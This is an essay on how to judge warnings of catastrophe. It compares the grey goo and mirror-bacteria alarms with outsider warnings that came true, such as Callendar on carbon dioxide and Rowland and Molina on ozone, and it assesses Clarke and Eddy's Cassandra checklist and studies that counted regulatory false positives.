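
In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a book about machines he called assemblers, which could build things atom by atom. Enough assemblers working together could make almost anything cheaply, and the quickest way to get enough was to have them build more assemblers. Most of the book is hopeful, but Drexler warned that machines able to copy themselves from common materials might escape, spread "like blowing pollen" and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". This became known as the grey goo problem.

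Nobody could test for grey goo the way programmers could test for the Y2K bug, by setting a computer's clock forward, because no assembler existed. No established field was responsible for judging whether one ever would. Chemists knew how atoms bond and biologists knew how cells copy themselves, but neither group studied machines of this kind. The dangers of advanced AI also began as a question without a field. The physicist Freeman Dyson had predicted self-reproducing machines in a 1972 lecture, which Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe as perhaps one of the earliest warnings from a scientist. A large field called nanotechnology grew up later, but it mostly did not study the question. Open Philanthropy (2015), in notes of a conversation with Drexler, explains that the word now often refers to largely unrelated work on materials and tiny devices.

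### The doubling arithmetic

Drexler imagined an assembler that copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Ten hours is long enough for 36 doublings:

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion assemblers

In less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, he wrote, if their supply of chemicals had not run out long before.

The most detailed attempt to put numbers on the danger came from a researcher at Zyvex, a company founded to develop assemblers. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, estimated that the smallest machine able to eat living things would have about 70 million atoms and weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg. The carbon in all living things would be enough for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of machines. One machine would need about 109 doublings to reach that mass:

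1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ × 2¹⁰⁹ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg

At 1,000 seconds each, 109 doublings take 30 hours. Freitas thought that 100 seconds might be possible, which would reduce this to three hours.

The multiplication is correct, but it is very weak evidence of danger. The fastest bacteria double every 15 to 20 minutes, almost as fast as Drexler's assembler, and by the same arithmetic a single one could outweigh all other life within two days. This never happens, because bacteria run out of food and other organisms eat them. The arithmetic doesn't account for how each copy would get its materials and energy, or what would happen to its waste heat. It also assumes that someone can build a machine that digests every kind of living thing, which no bacterium can do.

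### From Drexler to Prince Charles

Grey goo worried few people outside a small circle of enthusiasts until April 2000, when *Wired* magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Its author, Bill Joy, was the co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. He designed computers and had no standing in chemistry. Joy recounts that he read Drexler's book in the 1980s but stopped worrying after physicists persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. Then in 1999 a physicist told him that circuits made from single molecules had become practical. Joy reread the book and concluded that the breakthrough to assemblers was "quite likely within the next 20 years". This was a big leap, because a molecule that switches a current is much simpler than a machine that gathers raw materials and copies itself.

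Drexler had warned that certain kinds of accidents with assemblers must not happen. Joy added that grey goo could come from "a simple laboratory accident". When Freitas quoted Drexler's warning soon afterwards, he included Joy's sentence as if Drexler had written it. In the same article, Joy repeated the mistaken claim that someone had calculated a three-in-a-million risk from the first atomic bomb.

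Joy wanted scientists to give up research on self-copying technologies, an approach he called "relinquishment". The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions about robots had first alarmed Joy, disagreed. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, argued that these technologies were inevitable and should be managed through ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Joy had more influence on campaigners. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, credits Joy's article with introducing many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One of these groups, the Canadian ETC Group, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research. In 2002 Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a bestselling novel about a swarm of escaped nanomachines.

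In April 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about nanotechnology, and headlines said that he feared grey goo. The publicity added to the pressure for an official answer, and that June the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology as a whole. Charles wrote in the *Independent on Sunday* the following year that he had never used the phrase "grey goo" and did not believe that self-copying robots would devour the planet.

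### Energy, heat and detection

Freitas had already tried to answer Joy. He assumed that someone could build the machines, which he called replicators, and asked how fast they could consume the living world. Some limits on their speed were weak. Replicators drifting on the wind from one place would need about a month to cover the Earth, but if someone released them at a million evenly spaced sites, 40 minutes would be enough. Existing designs also needed sulphur, whose scarcity in living things could make copying up to 41 times slower unless designers found a substitute.

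Heat was the more serious limit. Freitas assumed that replicators would give off 100 million joules for every kilogram they built, and he applied this to the whole mass of living things, about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg:

100 million × 5 × 10¹⁵ = 5 × 10²³ joules

The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to become warmer to radiate more. An Earth that was 4 °C warmer would give off about 10¹⁶ extra joules a second. Replicators that kept the warming to that level would need:

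5 × 10²³ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or roughly 20 months

Faster replicators would heat the planet more, and Freitas expected people to detect them in time to respond.

The figure of 20 months is probably too long. Freitas himself estimated that burning every living thing would release only about 10²³ joules, and replicators that fed on living things would have no more energy than that to use. At the same amount of warming, releasing a fifth of the heat would take about four months.

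The programmer Hal Finney found other problems within weeks. Finney (2000) pointed out in *Freitas on Gray Goo* that the 20 months applied only to replicators meant to consume the world unnoticed, and that people would surely notice the loss of New York before the warming. Freitas had also considered replicators that let the average temperature rise to 27 °C, which would need about seven months. Finney calculated that these would need only three weeks if they wasted a tenth as much energy. He saw no reason to assume that advanced machines would be less efficient than plants, which by Freitas's figures waste less than half as much energy as the replicators.

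Finney also thought Freitas had made defence look too easy. To protect all plants and animals, Freitas proposed about 10²¹ tiny robots that would inspect every cell on Earth once a year. A society able to build those would be far ahead of one whose replicators were cruder than grass. Another of Freitas's scenarios, airborne replicators powered by sunlight, is alarming even on his own numbers. Instruments could detect them once they dimmed the Sun by 1 per cent, but they could blot it out about three and a half hours later. He thought better dust monitors could find them much earlier.

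Freitas's calculations show that replicators could not be both fast and inconspicuous. He made a better argument against the laboratory accident Joy feared, though in only a few lines of the paper. A machine that could eat every kind of living matter would be so hard to design that it was very unlikely to appear by accident. This argument doesn't rule out someone building one on purpose, and Freitas still recommended an immediate international moratorium on building non-biological machines that forage and copy themselves.

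### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought assemblers could not work and gave two reasons in *Scientific American* in 2001. To control a chemical reaction, an assembler would have to hold all the atoms around the reaction, but its fingers, also made of atoms, would be too fat to fit. The fingers would also be sticky, because an atom that bonded to one might not come off.

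Drexler and Smalley argued about this in four letters printed in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed the atom-placing fingers Smalley objected to. He pointed out that enzymes, and the ribosomes that assemble proteins in cells, already build molecules precisely without them. Smalley agreed that an assembler might use something like an enzyme, but added that enzymes need water and so could not make many of the materials an assembler was supposed to make. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, presents Smalley's agreement as a concession. Drexler answered that his machines would need neither enzymes nor water, because they would hold reactive molecules in position mechanically. Smalley did not believe that anyone could control chemistry that way.

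The New Atlantis (2004) judged that the exchange did not settle the matter and that the two men seemed to be talking past each other. This seems fair, because living cells prove that molecular machinery can copy itself, so Smalley could not rule out every kind of replicator, while Drexler could not point to a working example of the dry, rigid kind he had in mind. Smalley ended by accusing Drexler of scaring children. He had a reason to want the subject closed, since he believed talk of such dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology.

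### What the scientific academies and Drexler concluded

In their July 2004 report, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering said they had found no evidence that anyone would develop self-copying nanomachines in the foreseeable future. They advised regulators to concentrate on nanoparticles, which companies were already making and workers might inhale. Policymakers also turned their attention to nanoparticles. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* describes the particles' health and environmental effects as the only issue on which a broad consensus was forming.

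A month before the academies reported, Chris Phoenix and Drexler published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology*. They argued that the benefits of assemblers did not require machines that could copy themselves uncontrollably. A desktop factory could hold its tiny machines in fixed positions and supply them with prepared chemicals. The factory could build a second one, so output could still double repeatedly, but the machines inside could not move around or gather raw materials from the environment.

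The journal's publisher announced the paper in a press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004). In it, Drexler still said that runaway replicators were possible under the laws of physics, though not with the tools of the time. He and Phoenix wanted governments to prohibit them, but considered an arms race in other weapons a bigger danger. A week later, in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler complained that the scare had diverted attention from serious issues, including strategic competition. He also told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

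### Impossible, unnecessary or far off

These are different claims, though people often cite them together as proof that grey goo was nonsense. Smalley said that assemblers were impossible. If he was right, the alarm was unfounded, but no one has shown that all self-copying machines are impossible.

Phoenix and Drexler said that free-living replicators were unnecessary for manufacturing. This is a good reason to expect that manufacturers won't build them, which makes an accident much less likely. But someone who wants to cause harm might still build them, just as people have written many computer viruses that have no productive use.

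The two academies said in 2004 that the machines were far off. So far they have been right, and Joy's forecast has failed, since no one had built an assembler by 2020. But the academies were judging the technology of 2004, so someone has to check from time to time whether their conclusion still holds.

Grey goo is therefore an untested alarm. Joy's timetable was wrong, but Drexler's claim was about what would happen if people built certain machines, and nobody has built them. People sensibly set the alarm aside because other problems were more urgent, but that did not refute Drexler's claim, so grey goo is not a failed prediction like Ehrlich's famines.

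### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024 a group of scientists warned about mirror bacteria, which, like Drexler's assemblers, would copy themselves and do not yet exist. Many of the molecules of life could come in left-handed and right-handed versions, like a pair of gloves, but living things consistently use only one version of the main ones. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite versions. Smalley's objections to assemblers don't apply to them, because they would use the same chemistry as ordinary bacteria, in mirror image.

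The warning about mirror life also came from very different people than the grey goo warning did. Dozens of experts from many disciplines, including two Nobel laureates, worked for months on a 299-page technical report and an article in *Science*, according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that some of them had previously worked on creating mirror life and decided against it. The question spanned several fields, as grey goo had, but here each of the main fields existed and its specialists took part. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports that synthetic biologists lost their enthusiasm for mirror bacteria as they discussed the idea with scientists in other fields.

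Their main concern was that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises the feared result as disease in people, other animals and plants. Mirror bacteria might also have few natural predators. The scientists wrote that they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, and they called for a moratorium and a public debate.

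The signatories gave this warning early. In January 2025 the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* told American lawmakers that nobody could yet make mirror life, and that some scientists thought it was more than ten years away. The signatories believed that no one was still trying to make it. But in March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, according to BBC Science Focus.

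Institutions have taken the warning seriously. The immunologist Ruslan Medzhitov, who co-wrote it, told AAI (2025), the American immunologists' association, that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed". In 2025 scientists met to discuss the risks at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the US National Academies. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy refused to fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms.

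The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much related research to restrict. Scientists want to study individual mirror molecules, which are not alive and might lead to better drugs. *Mirror Life* (2025), a science blog post, describes a debate in *Nature* that September over what to restrict, including a commentary by Ting Zhu on whether work on the molecules should stop too.

Most of the measures so far are voluntary. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended an international code of conduct and promises from scientists and funders as a first step towards stronger government action. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) urged American policymakers to start work on laws and treaties at the same time, because these take a long time. It also advised against relying heavily on countermeasures.

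If all this succeeds, nobody will make mirror bacteria and the warning will remain as untested as Drexler's.

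## What separated these alarms from warnings that came true

Anyone deciding what to do about mirror bacteria has to judge the warning before events have tested it. That would be easier if false alarms shared a feature that true warnings lack. Studying false alarms alone can't reveal such a feature, because whatever they share may be just as common among warnings that came true. They have to be compared with correct warnings from people who were also outside the responsible field or had only just entered it.

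### Three outsiders who were right

In February 1938 Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer, told the Royal Meteorological Society that people were warming the Earth by burning fuel. He worked on climate alone at home and had no doctorate, according to Nautilus' *The Part-Time Climate Scientist*, but he had learned to do research in the laboratory of his father, a distinguished physicist. Callendar (1938), in *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature*, estimated that burning fuel had added 150 billion tons of carbon dioxide to the air in half a century, that three-quarters of it remained there, and that it was raising temperatures by 0.003 °C a year. He did not mean this as an alarm; Hawkins and Jones (2013), in *On increasing global temperatures*, quote him as expecting benefits, including crops further north and a delay in the return of "the deadly glaciers".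 He belongs in the comparison because his central claim was correct and later warnings about climate change depend on it.

Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, recalls that neither had significant experience in atmospheric chemistry when they began in 1973. But they did not stay outsiders for long, as Bonolis shows in *Prof. Dr. Mario José Molina > Research Profile*. They took their result to Harold Johnston at Berkeley, who had already studied the threat to ozone from supersonic aircraft.

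Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for England, realised in September 1933 that an atomic bomb might be possible if some element released more than one neutron for each one it absorbed. According to Nuclear Secrecy Blog, he had the idea more than five years before anyone discovered fission, and he patented it in Britain on condition that the patent stayed secret. By training he was the least clear outsider of the three, but OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office, describes him as "a relative unknown in the nuclear physics community" who found little support for a large research project.

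### Seven possible marks of a false alarm

The table compares these three warnings with seven false or disputed alarms, counting the two collider fears as one. The column on unknown physics is based on what people knew at the time of the warning, and the other columns are based on what they know now. "At first" means that the mark was present for some years and then disappeared. Many of the entries are judgment calls, and another reader might change several of them.

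| Case | Needed unknown physics or an unseen substance | Nature had already tried it | Specialists turned against it | Evidence failed to grow | Famous version outran the core claim | People had time to adapt | Warner lacked credentials or had something to sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning atmosphere | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Polywater | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
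| Colliders | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| New Madrid | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Famines | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Y2K | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Grey goo | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Callendar | No | No | At first | At first | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| CFCs and ozone | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
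| Szilard | Yes | No | At first | At first | No | Partly | Partly |

### Marks that do not sort the cases

Weak credentials don't distinguish these alarms from the warnings that came true, partly because all ten cases involve outsiders of some kind. The table therefore can't show whether credentials matter among warnings in general, but it does show that they are a poor guide once the warner is known to be an outsider. Callendar had almost as little formal standing in meteorology as Browning had in seismology. When Callendar spoke in 1938, Sir George Simpson, who would soon head the society, called the link between carbon dioxide and temperature "rather a coincidence" and implied that a non-expert could not understand the atmosphere well enough to calculate such things.

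Having something to sell is no better a sign that an alarm is false. Browning sold a newsletter, but Szilard held a patent on the process that worried him. Critics can also have money at stake. EDF, an American environmental group, recalls that the trade magazine *Aerosol Age* accused Rowland and Molina of being Soviet agents out to destroy capitalism.

Dependence on unknown physics does not reliably separate false alarms from real ones. The alarms about strangelets, extra dimensions and assemblers all depended on it, but so did the atomic bomb in 1933, when nobody had seen an element that multiplied neutrons and Szilard's first guess, beryllium, was wrong. Someone who applied this test then would have dismissed the bomb. The same test would not have ruled out the polywater alarm in 1969, because good chemists believed they had polywater in their tubes.

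Time to adapt has more to do with how much harm a danger does than with whether it is real, as famine and Y2K both showed. Ozone loss was also slow, but people could not quickly undo it. Rowland gives the average lifetime of one common CFC, CCl₃F, as 50 years. If everyone stopped releasing it today, the share still in the air after 50 years would be:

e^(−50/50) ≈ 0.37, or 37 per cent

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) projected some thousands of extra skin cancers over the following 50 years from damage already under way. So having time before a disaster is reassuring only if people will notice the harm while they can still reverse it.

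The most famous versions of the famine, Y2K and grey goo alarms greatly exaggerated a real problem or a careful conditional claim. But true warnings get exaggerated too. Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism official, told an audience at MIT that the sea could rise by 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075, according to MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*. This was far above the consensus estimate, but if it proves wrong, Callendar's claim that carbon dioxide emissions warm the climate will still be correct. People who hear an extreme version of a warning should therefore test the more modest claim behind it.

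### Marks that do sort them, and how soon

The most useful early sign of a false alarm is that the supposedly dangerous conditions have already occurred in nature without disaster. This is at least partly true of five of the seven false or disputed alarms and of none of the three true warnings. The test can also be applied without hindsight, as Donahoe's critics did while many chemists still believed in polywater and physicists did before RHIC started. The same argument could not have reassured Rowland and Molina, because CCl₃F has no known natural source and was not in the atmosphere before industry made it.

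Looking for a harmless natural precedent does not help with dangers that arise inside new human systems, so it would not have exposed the exaggerations about famine or Y2K. The precedent also has to match the feared event in the relevant way. A uranium bomb needs one form of uranium at a purity that does not occur in nature, so a sceptic in 1933 could not have ruled one out by noting that stray neutrons had struck every element in the Earth's crust for billions of years without causing an explosion.

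The reaction of specialists and the growth of evidence sort the cases even better, but only eventually. With ozone, both took about a year to become informative. Rowland and Molina had worked out that CFCs would drift up to about 25 or 30 kilometres, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and free their chlorine. Each chlorine atom would then destroy ozone in a cycle of two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

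ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the cycle unchanged and can react again, so one atom removes about 100,000 ozone molecules. Chemists had already measured in the laboratory how fast chlorine reacts with the main gases in the stratosphere. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had found the same cycle in 1973 but knew of no large source of chlorine.

The calculation also predicted how the amount of CCl₃F should fall with height, which other people could measure. In 1975 two research groups used balloons to collect air, and their measurements closely matched the prediction. Ten years later Joe Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen from 300 to 320 units in the 1960s to below 200 in 1984. This loss confirmed the warning in a form that its originators had not forecast, and Rowland called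 it the greatest surprise of the story.

EDF reports that for ten years after the 1974 paper, no university chemistry department invited Rowland to lecture. This disfavor among chemists in general is much weaker evidence about the claim than the response of people who had checked the calculation or sampled the air.

Callendar's findings on carbon dioxide took far longer to be accepted. Hawkins and Jones write that most scientists dismissed them until better measurements of how the gas absorbs infrared light came in the 1940s and 1950s. In 1960 Charles Keeling began to publish measurements showing that carbon dioxide was rising. Callendar died in 1964, and Nautilus places the start of a scientific consensus at around 1990.

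Callendar's critics were wrong to dismiss the mechanism, but some of their early doubts about what the temperatures proved were reasonable. Callendar calculated that carbon dioxide should be warming the planet by 0.03 °C a decade, while thermometers showed 0.06 °C. He took this as support, though it also meant that something else might be causing half of the warming. Archer (2011) writes in *The Sky is Rising!* that scientists now think the human influence did not stand out from natural variation until the 1970s. Hawkins and Jones suspect that the early warming had both natural and human causes. Callendar's temperature record was excellent. He compiled it by hand from 147 weather stations, and its ups and downs correlate at 0.81 with those in a modern record that uses many more.

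The evidence also grew slowly because so few people were looking for it. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated the effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, but *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming* (Physics Today, 1997) reports that scientists learned almost nothing of value about global warming in the next half-century. By contrast, chemists had tried hard to confirm polywater. A lack of new evidence counts against an alarm only if people have looked for it in the right places.

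Szilard's case is the most awkward for applying these marks early, because he turned against the idea himself for a time. In *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalls suspecting that indium split under neutron bombardment, because it seemed to have more radioactive forms than it should. He spent two weeks experimenting in Rochester, New York, and found an ordinary explanation. He then abandoned the chain reaction and, in 1938, wrote to the British Admiralty to suggest withdrawing his patent. Chemists in Berlin split uranium before the end of that year.

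By the autumn before fission was discovered, Leo Szilard's idea of a nuclear chain reaction had gone five years without progress and he had given up on it. A reviewer could reasonably have dismissed it then. Even after the discovery, Enrico Fermi's first response to the idea was "Nuts!", according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It. Asked to explain, Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote. Rabi had a good point, since a specialist who rejects a claim may still give it odds high enough to justify action, and the public often hears only the rejection.

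### Clarke and Eddy's checklist

In *Warnings* (2017), Clarke and R. P. Eddy, who had both worked at the National Security Council, tried to distinguish sound warnings from false alarms systematically. They studied people who had foreseen disasters but were ignored by officials, and called them Cassandras, after the Trojan princess in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed. Their cases were Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident, mining disasters in West Virginia, the rise of the Islamic State, Bernard Madoff's investment fraud and the financial crisis of 2008.

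From these they drew a "Cassandra Coefficient" of 24 factors. Clarke explains in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras* that it examines the person giving the warning, the issue, the decision-makers and the critics. A warning scores higher if, for example:

- nothing like the predicted event has happened before
- responsibility for acting is spread among many officials
- the decision-makers lack the expertise to follow the evidence
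- the person warning is a proven expert who works from data, and perhaps has an off-putting personality
- the critics have a personal or professional stake in the matter

Garber (2017), in a review also titled *Warnings*, notes that Clarke and Eddy do not treat the factors as a formula. An analyst has to weigh them by judgment.

The trouble is where the factors came from. To know whether a feature is informative, one needs its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the feature is if a warning is true than if it is false. Suppose that eight in ten accurate warners are off-putting. If only two in ten false alarmists are, the feature is valuable:

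0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4

If eight in ten false alarmists are off-putting too, it is worthless:

0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1

A collection of accurate warnings can show how often they share a trait, but not how often false alarms share it too. Clarke and Eddy built their Cassandra Coefficient from cases that came true, although they know that most predictions of doom deserve to be ignored and their book briefly discusses Y2K and *The Population Bomb*.

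Wagner's campaign against the LHC was a false alarm, but it would score many points on a checklist of features shared by warnings that came true. The disaster he predicted had no precedent, the judges could not assess the physics, no court would take responsibility for the question, and his critics worked for the laboratory that wanted to run the collider. He would lose points mainly for his limited expertise and data.

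Many of the factors also explain why people ignore a warning, which is separate from whether it is true. Clarke and Eddy say the coefficient suggests both that a warning is likely to be accurate and that people may fail to heed it. A warning can therefore score well partly because people disbelieve it, even though they disbelieve false warnings too.

The checklist doesn't clearly work on its own examples either. In Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), a professional investor applied it to the warnings about Madoff and concluded that they deserved somewhat low priority. He also doubted that the person who foresaw the near-collapse of Citigroup in 2008 was special, because thousands of similarly competent people issue warnings about companies. Ralph Gonzalez, a reader of Clarke's article, made the same point by saying that if he started a blog for every major city and predicted an economic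 disaster in each, a few of the blogs would look brilliant.

Clarke and Eddy have a reasonable defence, because they leave readers to decide whether today's warnings are right and offer the coefficient as a way to choose which ones deserve a closer look. Checking a warning this way takes little effort, so a crude filter may be good enough. It would be a mistake, though, to use the score as evidence that the predicted disaster will happen.

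Two of Clarke's rules are aimed directly at accuracy. He said at MIT that a real Cassandra has to be an acknowledged expert in the field of the warning. That would exclude Callendar and Szilard, and probably Rowland and Molina in 1973. Despite this serious drawback, the rule may still be worthwhile for an office that receives thousands of warnings. His other rule is that Cassandras give their data to other experts and ask them to prove it wrong. This rule fits the ten cases better. Callendar took his figures to the country's leading meteorologists and answered their objections, Rowland and Molina went to Johnston, and Szilard tested his own idea and accepted the result when it failed. Browning never submitted his prediction to seismologists. But Dudley published his argument where Bethe could answer it, and Rössler sent his to journals, so a claim can be false even when the person making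 it is open to criticism, though that openness makes the error easier to find.

### When every argument sounds convincing

Judging the argument alone can mislead a reader without specialist knowledge, as the writer Scott Alexander explains in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals, which convinced him again that Velikovsky was right.

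He escaped by reading other fringe historians. Each seemed to have proved his theory, but the theories contradicted one another. Noah's flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. At least some of these arguments had to be false, and he had found them all convincing. He concluded that he could not judge a theory of ancient history by whether it convinced him, and he decided to accept what professional archaeologists believed.

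If false arguments persuade as well as true ones, the likelihood ratio of a persuasive argument is 1. Someone who gave a claim a 1 per cent chance before hearing the argument should still give it 1 per cent afterwards.

The arithmetic of doubling shows how this can happen with warnings of catastrophe. Szilard's chain reaction multiplies in the same way as Drexler's assemblers. If every neutron splits an atom and releases two more, then after 80 doublings the number of atoms splitting is:

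2⁸⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴

That is about half a kilogram of uranium, enough to destroy a city. Both calculations are correct, and a non-specialist would probably find them equally impressive. They differ in whether the doubling can continue, and nobody can tell that from the arithmetic.

Alexander limits his advice to fields that he knows little about and where bad arguments are notoriously persuasive, and he still trusts his own reasoning on most things. He is also glad that some people never learn this kind of caution, because they are the only ones who can discover that an accepted belief is wrong. Callendar was one of them. A shopkeeper who sided with Simpson in 1938 was reasonable and did no harm, but if every meteorologist had refused to examine an outsider's argument, nobody would have corrected the mistake.

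A non-specialist can still check many things without knowing physics. They can check whether the warner's record is what people say it is, and Browning's was not. They can also check whether the frightening version of an idea matches the original, and Joy's account of grey goo did not match Drexler's.

Specialists' responses also help a reader judge a warning. Bethe answered fears of a burning atmosphere with temperatures and reaction rates, while Simpson's answer to Callendar was partly about Callendar himself. A reply that addresses the mechanism is more useful, even to a reader who can't follow every step, because other specialists can attack it. If they do, and the warner's claim keeps losing support, that is a good reason to stop worrying. A reader can also ask what the warner expects people to observe in the next year or two, and later check whether they did. Rowland and Molina's warning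 passed that test when balloon measurements supported it. A warning without such a prediction may still be true, but a non-specialist has little reason to believe it except trust.

### How little ten cases can prove

These ten cases are not a representative sample, because people remember Callendar, Rowland, Molina and Szilard for being right, and Ehrlich for being famous and wrong. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces a 72-page study of Szilard by saying that people cite him as someone who foresaw a disruptive technology and acted to reduce the risk. Most outsiders whose equally careful predictions failed without attracting notice have no such literature about them.

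The true warnings are also few, and none is a perfect example of an outsider alarm. Callendar thought the warming would do good, Rowland and Molina worked with specialists almost from the start, and Szilard was a physicist writing about physics. A stricter definition could exclude them all, leaving no true warnings for the comparison.

With only three true warnings, luck alone could make a useless mark look good. Suppose a mark has nothing to do with truth and turns up in half of all warnings. The chance that it is missing from all three true ones is:

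0.5³ = 0.125, or one in eight

With seven such marks, each independent of the others, the chance that at least one is missing from all three is:

1 − 0.875⁷ ≈ 0.61

So even if none of the marks meant anything, a table like this one would probably contain one that seemed to single out false alarms. The natural-experiment test deserves more confidence only because there is a physical reason for it to work. If heavy nuclei have collided in space for billions of years without harm, that is evidence that colliders are safe, regardless of how the polywater and New Madrid alarms turned out.

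## How often alarms prove false: the attempts to count

Ten cases can't show how often alarms prove false. Two groups of researchers have compiled longer lists. One examined 88 alleged false alarms and agreed that four were false, while the other examined 26 alarms and judged all of them wrong. Much of the difference comes from how the groups chose and labelled their cases.

### Four out of 88

The precautionary principle tells regulators to act against a plausible danger before they have proof. Critics commonly complain that this leads to many false positives. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tested that complaint in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases that somebody had called over-regulation. They found 88, most of them in four works.

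A case counted as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and there was later "high confidence" that the danger was absent. Four cases passed: the swine flu vaccination of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. Saccharin, a sweetener, had to carry a warning label in the United States from 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but most scientists now think it does not do so in people. Irradiation kills bacteria and insects in food. American regulators withdrew their approval of irradiated bacon in 1968 after worrying results in animals, but later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided to have more maize planted because it expected leaf blight to destroy much of the harvest, but the expected losses did not occur.

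Hansen and Tickner list a verdict for each of the 88 cases, which add up as follows.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
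| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Four out of 88 is about 5 per cent, but this depends heavily on the definition. If all 32 undecided dangers turned out to be harmless, the share would rise to 41 per cent. Counting the 11 unregulated alarms as false too would make it 53 per cent:

(4 + 32 + 11) ÷ 88 ≈ 0.53

That is an extreme assumption, but nothing in the list rules it out.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, thought the project an excellent idea but objected that it counted many highly uncertain risks as real. He complained, for example, that Hansen and colleagues treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. For dioxin, he said, they took an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the danger was real. If Cox is right, some of the 28 "real" risks may be false positives.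 But correcting the labels would mainly enlarge the undecided group, because an uncertain risk has not been shown to be false.

The labels also lack a category for exaggerated alarms. Hansen and Tickner call acid rain a real risk because it damaged some highly sensitive forests, such as high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States, although most forests showed no known damage. But they count the maize disease as a false positive, even though it did return and was just less harmful than officials had expected. Both might be better described as overblown alarms.

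The biggest limitation is that the 88 cases are all warnings that critics had called false alarms. The list leaves out warnings that nobody disputed and false positives that nobody complained about. The study therefore shows how often critics' accusations met a demanding standard, which is useful when a critic produces a long list of supposed scares, but it doesn't show how often warnings are false. The evidence doesn't fully support the researchers' conclusion that concern about false positives is not a reasonable argument against the precautionary principle.

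### Twenty-six out of 26

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, wanted to predict how the alarm about global warming would turn out. They used structured analogies, a method that looks at the outcomes of similar past situations. For *The Global Warming Alarm* they gathered 71 suggested analogies from the literature and from experts, and kept 26. Each of these had to involve a forecast of human catastrophe caused by people's effects on the physical environment, endorsement by experts, politicians and the media, and calls for strong action.

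Green and Armstrong reported in *Forecasting global climate change* (2014) that the forecasts behind all 26 alarms they examined were wrong. Governments had acted on 23 of the alarms, and Green and Armstrong judged that the measures did harm in 20 cases and good in none.

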